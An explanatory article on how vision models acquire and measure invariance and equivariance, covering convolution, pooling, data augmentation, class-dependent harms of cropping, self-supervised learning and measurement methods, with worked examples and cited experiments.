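# Choosing which invariances and equivariances a vision model should have

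## What are invariance and equivariance, and how does a model come to have them?

Invariance and equivariance describe how a computer vision model's output responds when its input changes. A model is invariant to a change if its output stays the same, and equivariant if its output changes in a matching, predictable way. An image classifier, which takes a picture and returns one label such as "cup", has to return the same label when the cup is further to the left or under a warmer lamp. But a classifier that is invariant to too many changes loses the differences its labels depend on, so whoever builds it has to choose which changes it should be invariant to.

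### Two definitions

Suppose two photographs show the same cup on a table, but the cup is a little further to the right in the second. A classifier should answer "cup" both times. An object detector, which draws a rectangle (a bounding box) around each object it finds, should move its box to the right by the same amount. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) uses these two tasks to distinguish invariance from equivariance, since classifying an object calls for invariance to a shift and locating it calls for equivariance.

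In symbols, let x be the image, T the change and f the model:

- Invariance: f(Tx) = f(x)
- Equivariance: f(Tx) = T′f(x)

Here T′ is the change in the output that matches T. It need not look like T. In the example, T moves thousands of pixels, while T′ adds one number to the horizontal coordinates of a box. When T′ leaves the output unchanged, the formula for equivariance becomes the formula for invariance. Strictly speaking, then, invariance is a special case of equivariance, as Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues point out in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*. Below, "equivariant" refers to outputs that do change.

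Neither invariance nor equivariance is enough to make a model good. A program that answers "cup" to every photograph is perfectly invariant to every transformation. In a less extreme case, Kvinge and colleagues found that the final predictions of networks with random, untrained weights varied less under rotation than those of trained networks, probably because an untrained network's output hardly changes with its input.

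### Groups and orbits

If a classifier's output stays the same when a picture is rotated by 90°, it should also stay the same after two such rotations. Mathematicians describe transformations that combine in this way as a transformation group, which is a set of reversible changes where combining any two, or undoing any one, gives another change in the set. For example, the rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a group. Rotating a picture by 90° and then by 180° is the same as rotating it by 270°, and another 90° returns it to its original position.

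The orbit of an image is the set of all versions of it that the group can produce. The table shows the orbit of a four-pixel image, with brightness values from 1 to 4, as it is turned clockwise.

| Turn | Top row | Bottom row | Sum of the pixels | Place of the brightest pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 2 | 3 4 | 10 | bottom right |
| 90° | 3 1 | 4 2 | 10 | bottom left |
| 180° | 4 3 | 2 1 | 10 | top left |
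| 270° | 2 4 | 1 3 | 10 | top right |

The sum is invariant under the group. The position of the brightest pixel is equivariant because it moves from corner to corner with the image as the image turns. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein (2025), in *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*, describe an invariant function as one that collapses the whole orbit to a single value. The group structure also means that only invariance to the 90° turn T needs to be checked. If f(Tx) = f(x) for every image x, then f(TTx) = f(Tx) = f(x), and invariance to all four turns follows. Because every turn has an inverse, two orbits are either identical or have no image in common.

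Many everyday changes to a picture do not form a group. Zooming in cuts off the picture's border, and no later step can restore it. The textbook *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) explains that small distortions do not form a group either, because a long series of them adds up to a large one, which can alter what the picture shows. For such cases, the book replaces exact invariance with the weaker requirement that the output change at most in proportion to the size of the distortion.

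### Invariance from the architecture

*Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, 2021) lists three possible sources of a model's invariances: its architecture, data augmentation, and variation already in the training data.

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a simple non-linear function. The architecture is the network's fixed plan, and training sets the weights. A convolutional layer, the building block of convolutional neural networks (CNNs), applies the same few weights at every position in the image. This weight sharing makes the layer equivariant to shifts.

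The strip holds the values 0, 1, 2, 0, 0 and forms a ring, so the last pixel is the left-hand neighbour of the first. The filter replaces each pixel with the sum of its two neighbours, so its weights are 1, 0 and 1, the same as in a worked example in *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021).

| | Input | Output of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 1 2 0 0 | 1 2 1 2 0 |
| Shifted right by one | 0 0 1 2 0 | 0 1 2 1 2 |

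The lower output is the upper one moved right by one place. The output at position u is a·x(u−1) + b·x(u) + c·x(u+1). Shifting the input right by one place replaces x(u) with x(u−1), so the new output at u is a·x(u−2) + b·x(u−1) + c·x(u), which is the old output at u−1. This works because a, b and c are the same at every position. If the weights at the middle position were ten times as large, the original strip would give 1, 2, 10, 2, 0 and the shifted strip 0, 1, 20, 1, 2, and neither output would be a shifted copy of the other.

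Conversely, *Geometric Deep Learning* shows that every shift-equivariant linear map on such a ring is a convolution. Requiring equivariance therefore reduces the number of free weights. An unrestricted linear layer from five pixels to five pixels has 25, while a shift-equivariant one has 5, or 3 if its filter covers only a pixel and its two neighbours. With fewer weights to learn, training can require fewer examples, provided that the assumption behind the restriction is right.

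Real images don't wrap around, so convolution is equivariant to shifts only if one ignores what happens at the edges. Nor is it invariant to shifts, though the literature often confuses the two properties. *Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) attributes the widespread belief that CNNs are shift-invariant by construction to this confusion.

### Pooling, and what it throws away

A network needs a step that discards position to turn an equivariant map into an invariant answer. This step is usually pooling, which summarises many values by their maximum, sum or average. In the five-pixel example, both outputs have a maximum of 2 and a sum of 6, so a classifier that receives only the maximum, or only the sum, gives the same answer whether or not the strip has moved. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) treats building an equivariant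 representation and then pooling it as a general recipe.

The recipe works only if the network keeps the output at every position. Many networks subsample, keeping only some of the outputs to save computation. If a network keeps only the first, third and fifth values above, the original strip leaves 1, 1, 0 and the shifted strip leaves 0, 2, 2. The maxima are now 1 and 2, so the maximum is no longer invariant to the shift. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) warns that standard subsampling does not guarantee invariance to shifts.

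Even where pooling works perfectly, it discards more than position. The values 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 have the same maximum and sum as 1, 2, 1, 2, 0, but no shift turns one into the other. Sanborn and Miolane (2023), in *A General Framework for Robust G-Invariance in G-Equivariant Networks*, call this excessive invariance, because the maximum and average stay the same not only when an image is shifted or rotated, but also when its pixels are randomly shuffled, which can destroy the picture. An attacker can exploit this by designing an input that pools to the same value as a quite different one.

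Their remedy is a complete invariant, a summary that removes the effect of the group and keeps everything else about the signal. They use the triple correlation, which multiplies the signal by two shifted copies of itself and adds up the products, once for every pair of shifts. For shifts of zero and one, this means squaring each value, multiplying it by its right-hand neighbour and summing the results. The row 1, 2, 1, 2, 0 gives 8, its shifted copy also gives 8, and the shuffled row 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 gives 13. For five positions, the full triple correlation has 25 entries, many of them duplicates, whereas the maximum is one number.

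The order of the steps matters for the same reason. Pooling at the first layer would discard too much, since *Geometric Deep Learning* shows that a linear function that is invariant to shifts can use only the average colour of an image. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) observes that distinct objects then become indistinguishable. CNNs therefore stack many equivariant layers, which can pick out edges and then parts of objects, and pool over the whole image only near the end. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) found that trained CNNs still carry some information about position after global pooling, because some channels (the outputs of a layer's individual filters) respond mainly to one region of the image, such as its left side.

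### Invariance from augmentation and from the data

Data augmentation means training on randomly transformed copies of the data, usually with the labels unchanged. To make a classifier ignore position, we shift each photograph of a cup by a random amount and keep the label "cup". For a detector, we must also shift the box in the label. A popular method, the random resized crop, cuts out a patch covering 8 to 100 per cent of the picture's area and resizes it, typically to 224 by 224 pixels. The patch can lie anywhere, so the object's position in the crop varies. Its size varies too, because resizing a small patch enlarges the object, by up to 12.5 times in area.

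Weight sharing in the architecture makes the equation hold for every input, including images unlike any in the training set, whereas augmentation only trains the model to satisfy it on the training images. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) shows that for ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights, training on infinitely many transformed copies gives the same solution as forcing the weights to be invariant from the start. This equivalence does not hold for deep networks. Bouchacourt and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on shifted and rotated images were still not invariant to those shifts and rotations in testing.

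A model can also learn an invariance from data, without the designer building it in. If the training photos show cups on the left, on the right and in the middle, position is a poor clue to whether something is a cup, and training tends to produce a model that does not rely on it. This is useful for changes that have no neat formula, such as lighting or the age of a face, because nobody has to write down the transformation. But the model can learn only from the variation that its training data contains.

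"Bias" has two meanings here. An inductive bias is an assumption built into a model or training method before training, which favours some solutions over others. Some inductive bias is unavoidable because many different rules fit any finite training set. Weight sharing and the choice to augment with shifts are both inductive biases. A dataset bias is a regularity in the collected data, such as centred or upright objects, that may not hold where the model is used.

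Wang, Sun and colleagues (2022) use a thought experiment in *Equivariance and Invariance Inductive Bias for Learning from Insufficient Data* to show how dataset bias and inductive bias interact. Suppose that every swan in the training set is white, while the dogs come in all colours. The rules "swans are white" and "swans have a beak and wings" then fit the data about equally well. A deep network tends to learn the colour rule, because its early layers pick up simple features such as colour easily, and training does little to move it beyond those features once they suffice. The dataset bias lets both rules fit, and the network's inductive bias favours the one that fails on black swans.

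Poses have biases of this kind too. Lawrence and colleagues contrast baseballs, which appear in photographs at any angle, with coffee mugs, which mostly appear with the handle at the side. They use the term symmetry bias for cases where some members of an orbit are more common than others.

### Two assumptions behind every chosen invariance

Building an invariance into a classifier means assuming that the transformation does not change the correct label and that transformed inputs will occur when the classifier is used. Lawrence and colleagues call the first assumption explicit and the second implicit. They state the second in a strong form, that an image and its transformed version are about equally likely, and note that theoretical results on the benefits of equivariance and augmentation almost always rely on it.

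Either assumption can fail while the other holds. The upside-down digits in the table come from *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023).

| | Transformed images occur | Transformed images hardly ever occur |
|---|---|---|
| Label stays the same | A 0, which still looks like a 0 | A 4, which nobody writes upside down |
| Label changes | A 6, which becomes a 9 | A mirrored chest X-ray, with the heart on the right |

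Only the 0 meets both conditions, a case the paper calls correct equivariance. The 6 is a case of incorrect equivariance, which training cannot fix. If 6s and 9s were equally common and exact rotations of each other, a classifier invariant to half-turns would have to give both the same label and would get at least half of them wrong. The problem is less severe in real handwriting. Lawrence and colleagues prefer to treat 6 and 9 as distinct digits that look alike, since classifiers can still learn to separate them. Under that assumption, a turned 6 keeps its label but fails the occurrence condition. The two assumptions are clearly distinct in the formulas but can be hard to tell apart in actual images.

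The upside-down 4 is a case of extrinsic equivariance, in which the transformation produces an image that doesn't occur in the data. Invariance causes no errors here, but it may not help either, and it prevents the model from using orientation to tell other digits apart. Lawrence and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which equivariance to rotation improved digit recognition only when the experimenters had rotated the digits. The X-ray case is more dangerous because the failure is easy to miss. A heart on the right is a rare condition, so invariance to mirroring would barely lower the average accuracy of a system meant to detect it, but the system couldn't distinguish those patients from everyone else.

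The transformations a model will encounter depend on where it is used, and the training set may not reflect them. For example, a set of images of upright mugs suits a camera above a shop shelf, where mugs stand upright. A robot that empties dishwashers, unlike the shelf camera, also needs to recognise mugs lying on their sides, but a developer couldn't tell this from the images alone.

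## When does a transformation leave the right answer unchanged?

Many transformations preserve the label when they are mild but can change it when they are strong. A handwritten 6 tilted by 10° is still a 6, but after a half-turn it looks like a 9. A light crop of a photograph removes some background, whereas a severe one can remove the labeled object. A designer therefore has to specify how strong a transformation may be before judging whether it preserves the label, and even then the answer can differ between classes and between tasks.

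A classifier that is exactly invariant to a small transformation is also invariant to larger ones made by repeating it. If it gives the same answer before and after a 10° turn for every possible image, it also gives the same answer after eighteen such turns, which add up to a half-turn. Digit recognition needs only partial invariance. The classifier should keep answering "6" when an upright 6 is tilted by up to, say, 30°, but it should be able to change its answer beyond that. Data augmentation makes this easy because we choose the range of the random angles. Some methods learn the range from the data.

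### The accuracy ceiling

An invariant classifier gives one answer for a whole orbit. If the images in the orbit have different correct labels, that answer is wrong for some of them. The best choice is the commonest label, counting each image by how often it occurs. If this label accounts for a share m of the orbit, the classifier gets at least 1 − m of the orbit wrong. To find the total error, we average over the orbits and weight each one by P, the share of all images that belong to it:

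error ≥ sum over all orbits of P × (1 − m)

Wang and colleagues prove this bound in a form that also covers continuous groups and show that a sufficiently flexible invariant classifier can reach it. More training data doesn't help, because the limit follows from the invariance.

Suppose ten printed digits are equally common, and a half-turn turns 6 and 9 into each other but confuses no other pair. The 6s and 9s make up 20 per cent of the images. In each of their orbits, half the images are labelled 6 and half 9, so m is ½ and a classifier invariant to half-turns gets at least half of them wrong, which is 10 per cent of all images. The other eight digits have only one label per orbit, so they don't add to this minimum error. The classifier's accuracy is therefore at most 90 per cent.

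Errors can be concentrated in one class even when the average error is low. If 6s made up 15 per cent of the images and 9s only 5 per cent, the minimum error would fall to 5 per cent, but the best invariant classifier would call every 9 a 6.

Wang and colleagues compared an ordinary CNN with a network invariant to quarter-turns and mirror images. On printed digits, the CNN got 96.6 per cent right and the invariant network 92.5 per cent. Nearly all of the loss came from 6s, where accuracy fell from 94.9 to 63.1 per cent, and 9s, where it fell from 96.1 to 76.2 per cent. The invariant network scored a little above the 90 per cent ceiling, probably because the ceiling assumes that a turned 9 is identical to a 6, and in some fonts they differ slightly.

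The gap was smaller on MNIST, a standard test set of handwritten digits, where the CNN scored 98.2 per cent and the invariant network 96.2 per cent. Accuracy fell most on 2s, from 98.6 to 91.8 per cent, because a handwritten 2 flipped top to bottom resembles a 5. A designer who considered only 6 and 9 would have missed this. Calculating the ceiling in advance requires knowing how often each image occurs and which label each transformed version should have. A designer can make a fair guess at these for digits, but doing so for photographs is much harder.

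### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

So far, the terms correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance have described whole digits. Wang and colleagues also apply them to a single transformation of a single image, so all three can apply to the same digit. For a 6, equivariance to a 10° tilt is correct because the tilted digit also occurs and keeps its label. Equivariance to turning it upside down is incorrect if the result is a 9, and equivariance to mirroring it is extrinsic if nobody writes mirrored 6s.

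Only the incorrect cases lower the accuracy ceiling. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022), which introduced the three categories, concluded that incorrect equivariance always harms learning while extrinsic equivariance may help it. Wang and colleagues later found a task in which extrinsic equivariance did harm. A robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two sides of its workspace were different shades of grey, so mirroring a scene swapped the shades and produced an image that never occurred in the task. A network with built-in mirror equivariance could distinguish left from right only by using the shades. It succeeded in 71.5 per cent of trials, against 99.5 per cent for an ordinary CNN. The equivariant network could in principle have reached 100 per cent, but its symmetry ruled out the easy solution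 and left a harder one.

*On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) uses the same categories to study calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

It is debatable whether 6 and 9 are a case of incorrect equivariance, since Lawrence and colleagues treat them as distinct digits that look alike. They class the pair as distributional symmetry breaking, which they also call symmetry bias, rather than functional symmetry breaking. In functional symmetry breaking, the transformation changes the correct output in a way the symmetry does not allow.

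Their own experiment supports this for handwriting. A CNN trained and tested on MNIST digits rotated by random multiples of 90° still classified 97.6 per cent correctly. If 6s and 9s were indistinguishable after rotation, it could not have got much above 90 per cent. A CNN trained and tested on upright digits reached 98.8 per cent, so orientation helped only slightly.

If a printed font's 6 is exactly its 9 turned upside down, no classifier can tell them apart without knowing the orientation. People solve this by adding a mark, such as the line under the 6 on a billiard ball. The dispute is thus partly about how similar the shapes are, and partly about whether the right answer is the digit the writer meant or the one a reader sees.

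### Cropping helps most classes and hurts some

Photographs of different objects are rarely exact rotations of each other, but cropping can make them look alike. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022), Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun measured how random resized cropping affects individual classes. They trained ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each crop had to keep at least a set share of the picture, which they varied from 100 per cent (no cropping) to the usual 8 per cent. They averaged 20 training runs for each setting.

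Stronger cropping raised average accuracy, but accuracy on barn spiders fell from 68 to 46 per cent and on academic gowns from 62 to 40 per cent. The damage also carried over to another dataset, iNaturalist, which contains nature photographs in 10,000 classes. With a simple classifier fitted to iNaturalist on top of the frozen networks, accuracy on one class fell from 70 to 30 per cent as the cropping during the original training became stronger.

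Balestriero and colleagues offer label loss as one explanation. They gave cropped images to six trained networks and measured how well the networks recognised each class. On average, recognition got worse once a crop kept less than about 30 per cent of the image. For some classes 8 per cent was enough, while for others recognition began to decline at around 50 per cent. Because the test used networks rather than people, it shows when a label becomes hard for a model to recognise, which may happen before the evidence for the label has gone.

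However, label loss can't explain everything, because weight decay, which penalizes large weights and doesn't alter the images, also helped some classes and hurt others.

### How much of the harm is real?

ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, even if several would be right. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) repeated the cropping experiment and scored the networks against a second set of labels, which included every answer that human annotators had judged plausible for each image. Much of the apparent harm disappeared. The average drop in accuracy for the 50 classes with the largest losses shrank from 5 points to 1, and the number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37. Under the new labels, accuracy on barn spiders was highest with the strongest cropping.

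In many cases, cropping had only changed which of two acceptable labels the network predicted. To understand the rest, Kirichenko and colleagues looked at which classes the networks confused more often as cropping became stronger. They left out animals, whose labels are especially unreliable.

| Kind of confusion | Share of confusions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar objects | 53% | Frying pan and wok |
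| Objects that often appear together | 21% | Academic gown and mortarboard |
| Labels with almost the same meaning | 16% | "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" |
| Unrelated objects | 10% | Bath towel and pillow |

The third row is mostly harmless, since either label is acceptable. The second row contains real errors. A crop of a graduation photo may show only the mortarboard, and a network trained to label that crop "academic gown" may also give that label to a mortarboard on its own. The unrelated pairs are the rarest but the most worrying, because the labels have nothing in common and the confusion appears only with strong cropping.

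Kirichenko and colleagues explain the mechanism with cars and wheels. A severe crop of a car can leave only a wheel, while the label remains "car". The network learns to predict "car" for images of wheels, and its accuracy on the class "wheel" falls. As with 6 and 9, the transformed images of the two classes overlap, and the classifier can give only one answer for an image in the overlap. Cropping can therefore reduce accuracy on a class whose own labels remain correct, as it does here for "wheel".

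### Remedies for the classes that lose

The overlap between classes may explain why accuracy kept falling for the classes that cropping hurt, even after Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping those classes. The team concluded that cropping most of the classes is enough to bias the network on all of them. On Kirichenko and colleagues' account, the remedy changed the wrong classes, because it stopped cropping images of wheels but still cropped images of cars.

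Kirichenko and colleagues therefore weakened the cropping for classes like "car", which the network had begun to predict too often. For each of these classes, they chose the crop limit that minimized the total number of images wrongly assigned to the class and images of the class that the network missed. The table compares four policies on ResNet-50. The percentages in the first column are the smallest share of the picture that a crop can keep.

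| Cropping policy | Accuracy on all classes | Accuracy on the 50 hurt classes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class (8%) | 76.8% | 53.9% |
| Mild for every class (60%) | 74.7% | 59.1% |
| Strong, but none for the hurt classes | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| Strong, but weaker for 50 over-predicted classes | 76.7% | 56.3% |

The last policy recovered nearly half of the gain that mild cropping would have given the hurt classes, and it lowered average accuracy by only 0.1 points. This is good evidence for the overlap explanation. The method takes a lot of compute, though, because it requires first training networks at several crop strengths to find out which classes to adjust.

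The safe strength of a transformation also depends on the dataset. Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, tested three sets of small images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, accuracy on sandals peaked at 99.4 per cent when the crop removed 36 per cent of the height and width. Accuracy on coats began to fall at 10 per cent and was close to zero at 43 per cent. They trained only four networks per setting, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. A vision transformer, a type of network that divides the image into patches and relates them to one another, was less sensitive to cropping or responded differently. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) reports a similar problem with methods that mix two training images.

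Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024), in *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation*, change the training objective rather than the transformation. They argue that uneven accuracy between classes is a general phenomenon and that augmentation is only partly responsible. Their method gives more weight to classes with low accuracy as training proceeds. It also guarantees every class a minimum weight, because putting all the weight on the worst class would make the others deteriorate, and training would alternate between favoring different classes. On six datasets, the method made accuracy more even across classes with little effect on the average. But if a crop has removed the object, reweighting doesn't fix the cause, because the network still trains on an image with the wrong label.

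One could also keep the strong distortions and make the label less certain as they grow, which is called adaptive label smoothing. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) finds that this helps less when training combines several augmentations. The paper also notes that leading augmentation schemes still assume that every transformation preserves the label, and that more aggressive settings can violate this assumption and make the model overconfident.

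### The same change can matter in one task and not in another

Whether a transformation preserves the label depends on the task, so the image alone is not enough to judge it. Changing the colours of a photograph rarely changes which object it shows, but *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) gives the traffic light as an exception, because its label depends on its colour. Even then, a system that only counts traffic lights can ignore their colour, while one that decides whether a car may go must use it.

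This is a problem for self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on images without labels, because the developer who chooses the invariances may not know what the later tasks will be. In a common version, the network computes a list of numbers, called features, from each image. It learns to produce similar features for two augmented copies of the same image and different features for different images, so the augmentations determine the invariances. Afterwards, a developer freezes the network and fits a small model on its features for a particular task.

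In *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, Ericsson and Gouk (2021) tested how much this choice matters. They trained three ResNet-50s on ImageNet with the same self-supervised method, changing only the augmentations. The Spatial model used crops and horizontal flips, the Appearance model used colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur, and the Default model used all of these, as is usual.

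The models acquired the intended invariances. On a scale where 1 means the features stay the same, the Spatial model scored 0.70 under rotation and the Appearance model scored 0.09. Under a change of hue, they scored 0.42 and 0.99. The effect extended to real photographs, where the Spatial model's features changed least when the camera moved around an object, and the Appearance model's changed least when the colour of the lighting changed.

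The team then used the frozen features for several tasks. In the table, the flower column gives the share of flowers classified correctly. The other two give R², the share of the variation in the correct positions that the predictions explain, where 1 is perfect.

| Features | Flower species | Facial landmarks (300W) | Body pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Spatial | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
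| Appearance | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Default | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| All three joined | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

Flower species differ in colour and texture. The Appearance model had learned to ignore colour, and it did no better than an untrained network at telling the species apart. Finding facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, requires the positions that the Spatial model had learned to ignore, and that model scored below the untrained network. The contrast was weaker on body pose, where the two specialised models scored almost the same and the Default model beat both.

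The version of Wang and colleagues' bound for numerical outputs shows why invariance hurts landmark prediction. A fully invariant model must give the same number for every image in an orbit. Its mean squared error is lowest when that number is the average of the correct answers, and the error then equals their variance. Suppose an eye is equally likely to be 0, 100, 200 or 300 pixels from the left edge. A model invariant to these shifts does best by always answering 150, and its typical error, the square root of the variance, is about 112 pixels. The Spatial model was only approximately invariant, so it lost some of this position information, but not all of it.

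Ericsson and Gouk's remedy is to combine the features of all three models into one longer list, so that the features useful for the later task are available. This raised the landmark score from the Default model's 0.47 to 0.65, but lowered the flowers score by 0.02. Part of the gain could come from having more features, so they also combined the features of three separately trained Default models. That raised the landmark score only to 0.52, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the different invariances. The drawback is that this method requires running three networks instead of one.

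More recent methods try to keep both kinds of information in a single network. *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025) divides the features into an invariant part and an equivariant part and trains them with different objectives. It reports gains in tasks such as object detection and depth estimation. *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning* (2025) notes that the two objectives also rely on some of the same information, which the network learns twice if they are trained separately. Its method therefore coordinates the information they share and the information specific to each.

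In *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) apply the usual invariance objective only to the final output of a vision transformer and encourage equivariance in its middle layers. Those layers still hold one set of features for each image patch, laid out in a grid. When the image turns by 90°, the grid should turn with it, and an extra term in the training objective penalises the network if it doesn't. Cropping can't be part of this term because it isn't reversible, so Lee and colleagues use quarter-turns, flips and rescaling on a portion of each training batch.

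This raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.84 points and a standard object detection score by 1.7 points, with less than 1 per cent more training computation. When Lee and colleagues moved the equivariance term towards the output, the features became more equivariant but ImageNet accuracy fell. Two earlier methods that imposed both properties on the final output also became more accurate when they moved the equivariance term to a middle layer.

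## Which invariances do trained models have, and what gave them?

A developer who wants a classifier to ignore small rotations still has to check whether the trained network does. Comparing its accuracy on upright and rotated images is not enough, because accuracy stays the same if rotation turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones. Researchers therefore also measure invariance directly, and their choice of measure affects which models look invariant.

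### How to measure invariance

Bouchacourt and colleagues compare the features a network computes for an image with those it computes for the transformed image. They use cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers and not on how large the numbers are. A distance of 0.1 means little by itself, because some networks give every image similar features. The team therefore sets the distance d against a baseline b, which is the distance between one image and the transformed version of another, randomly chosen image:

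invariance = (b − d) / b

If d is 0.1 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.8. A score of 1 means the features don't change, and a score of 0 means the transformed image is as far from its original as from an unrelated picture.

Whether training on rotated images or building in equivariance gives a network more invariant features depends on how one measures the distance between features. Kvinge and colleagues compared ordinary CNNs trained on randomly rotated digits with CNNs that had equivariance to 45° turns built in. The equivariant networks had more invariant features by straight-line distance, but the ordinary networks did by cosine similarity relative to a baseline. Without the baseline, the equivariant networks again scored better, so the ordinary networks' advantage may come from spreading different images further apart. A network's features can also change when its predictions don't, and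 vice versa. The untrained networks in the same study had the least invariant features of all, even though their predictions hardly changed under rotation.

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, measure invariance from the network's predictions instead. Their score, effective invariance, is zero if the network gives different answers to the original and transformed images. If the answers agree, the score is √(p × p′), where p and p′ are the network's confidence in its answer to each image. For example, confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 give a score of 0.6.

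Effective invariance includes confidence because simpler comparisons can favour networks with low confidence. Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, is low when a network spreads its probability thinly over many classes for both images. In one of the paper's examples, it rates a low-confidence network as more invariant than a confident one, while effective invariance gives them 0.11 and 0.63 respectively. But including confidence means the score no longer measures invariance alone. A network that returns identical probabilities for both images, with 50 per cent on its top answer, is perfectly invariant but scores only 0.5. Because the score doesn't use labels, a program that answers "cup" to everything with full confidence scores 1.

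Neither measure shows whether a layer has lost information about a rotation or only moved it elsewhere. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) introduces two scores intended to separate these cases. A CNN layer produces a grid of values for each of its channels. Given a batch of images and their transformed copies, the method looks for pairs of patterns of grid positions, one in the original and one in the copy, whose values correlate as strongly as possible. The equivariance score is the average of these correlations. The invariance score multiplies each correlation by how closely the two patterns line up. If a transformation moves a bright spot from the left cell to the right cell, the left cell in the original perfectly predicts the right cell in the copy, so that pair counts fully towards equivariance but not at all towards invariance.

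Lin and colleagues checked the scores on grids they had transformed. Both scores were close to 1 for unchanged grids and close to 0 for random ones. After shifts, rotations and changes of size, the equivariance score stayed above 0.85, but the invariance score fell sharply. The scores detect only linear relationships, and they measure whether the values in a grid stay in place. A classifier that averages over the whole grid can give an invariant answer even if those values move.

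Very small movements cause a separate problem. Tests that shift images by whole pixels miss errors that appear when an object moves by half a pixel, as objects in front of a real camera do. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure how fast the output starts to change as a transformation begins. For a classifier's output f and a transformation T of strength t, the error is

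average over images of ‖d f(Tx)/dt at t = 0‖² / number of outputs

The derivative detects sub-pixel errors and can be used to work out how much each layer contributes to them. It can't show how a network behaves after a quarter-turn, because a network that is stable under tiny rotations can still fail on large ones.

### What training gave a small ImageNet network

The random resized crop changes both an object's position and its size. Bouchacourt and colleagues separated these two effects by training a ResNet18, a small CNN, on ImageNet with different augmentations.

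| Augmentation in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random resized crop | 70.05% |
| Shift of up to 30%, then a central crop of random size | 69.30% |
| Shift of up to 30% | 69.14% |
| Crop of fixed size at a random place | 67.93% |
| Central crop of random size | 67.84% |
| None | 63.49% |

Shifts alone brought 86 per cent of the gain from the full crop. Shifted copies are useful even for a convolutional network. The team confirmed that an untrained ResNet18 is equivariant to shifts but not invariant to them, so the network still has to learn to ignore position during training.

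Varying the size as well as the position added only 0.16 points, but the mix of crop sizes had a large effect. When the range of sizes stayed the same but most crops were very tight, accuracy fell to 63.74 per cent, about the same as with no augmentation. Tight crops enlarge the objects, so objects appeared much smaller in testing than in training. When most crops kept nearly the whole picture, accuracy was 69.32 per cent, because the sizes hardly varied. The best settings lay between these extremes.

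The team then measured the invariance of trained and untrained networks, with and without augmentation, for the ResNet18 and for a vision transformer.

| Transformation | Effect of training | Further effect of crops and flips |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | More invariant | Slightly more invariant |
| Brightness and other changes of appearance | More invariant | Unclear |
| Zooming in | Same on average, with less spread | Barely more invariant |
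| Rotation and shear | Less invariant | Unclear |

Architecture made little difference. The vision transformer was slightly more invariant to shifts than the CNN, even before training. Bouchacourt and colleagues concluded that the data is the main source of invariance. But they never varied the photographs, so "data" here means everything training contributes except augmentation, including the task of distinguishing 1,000 classes.

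They supported the conclusion by examining how ImageNet photographs differ. If two pictures of dogs differ mainly in brightness, brightening the darker one should make their features more similar. For each class, the team looked for the transformation that most increased the similarity between pairs of images. Of these, 78 per cent changed appearance, such as colour or lighting, and 22 per cent changed geometry. When the team allowed only geometric changes, the best option for 64 per cent of the classes was to leave the image alone. Rotation came first for textile-like classes such as velvet and wool, which have no usual way up. Transformations to which training had increased invariance were also more likely to rank among a class's top five.

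The effects in this search were small. The best transformation for each class raised similarity by 3.36 per cent on average, while the best single transformation for all classes raised it by only 0.02 per cent. The search could also detect only variation that simple image edits can imitate, which excludes changes such as a dog turning from face-on to profile. Still, the result casts doubt on using the same augmentations for every class. Random resized crops lowered accuracy on an average of 12.3 per cent of classes, by as much as 22 points. However, tailoring augmentations to each class did not significantly improve accuracy.

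### Do larger and newer models show the same pattern?

Bouchacourt and colleagues tested one CNN and one vision transformer, while Gruver and colleagues measured 410 pretrained classifiers, including CNNs, vision transformers and mixers (networks that combine image patches using fully connected layers). More accurate models were more stable under small shifts. Among models of similar accuracy, CNNs were not significantly more stable than the others, which supports the earlier finding about architecture.

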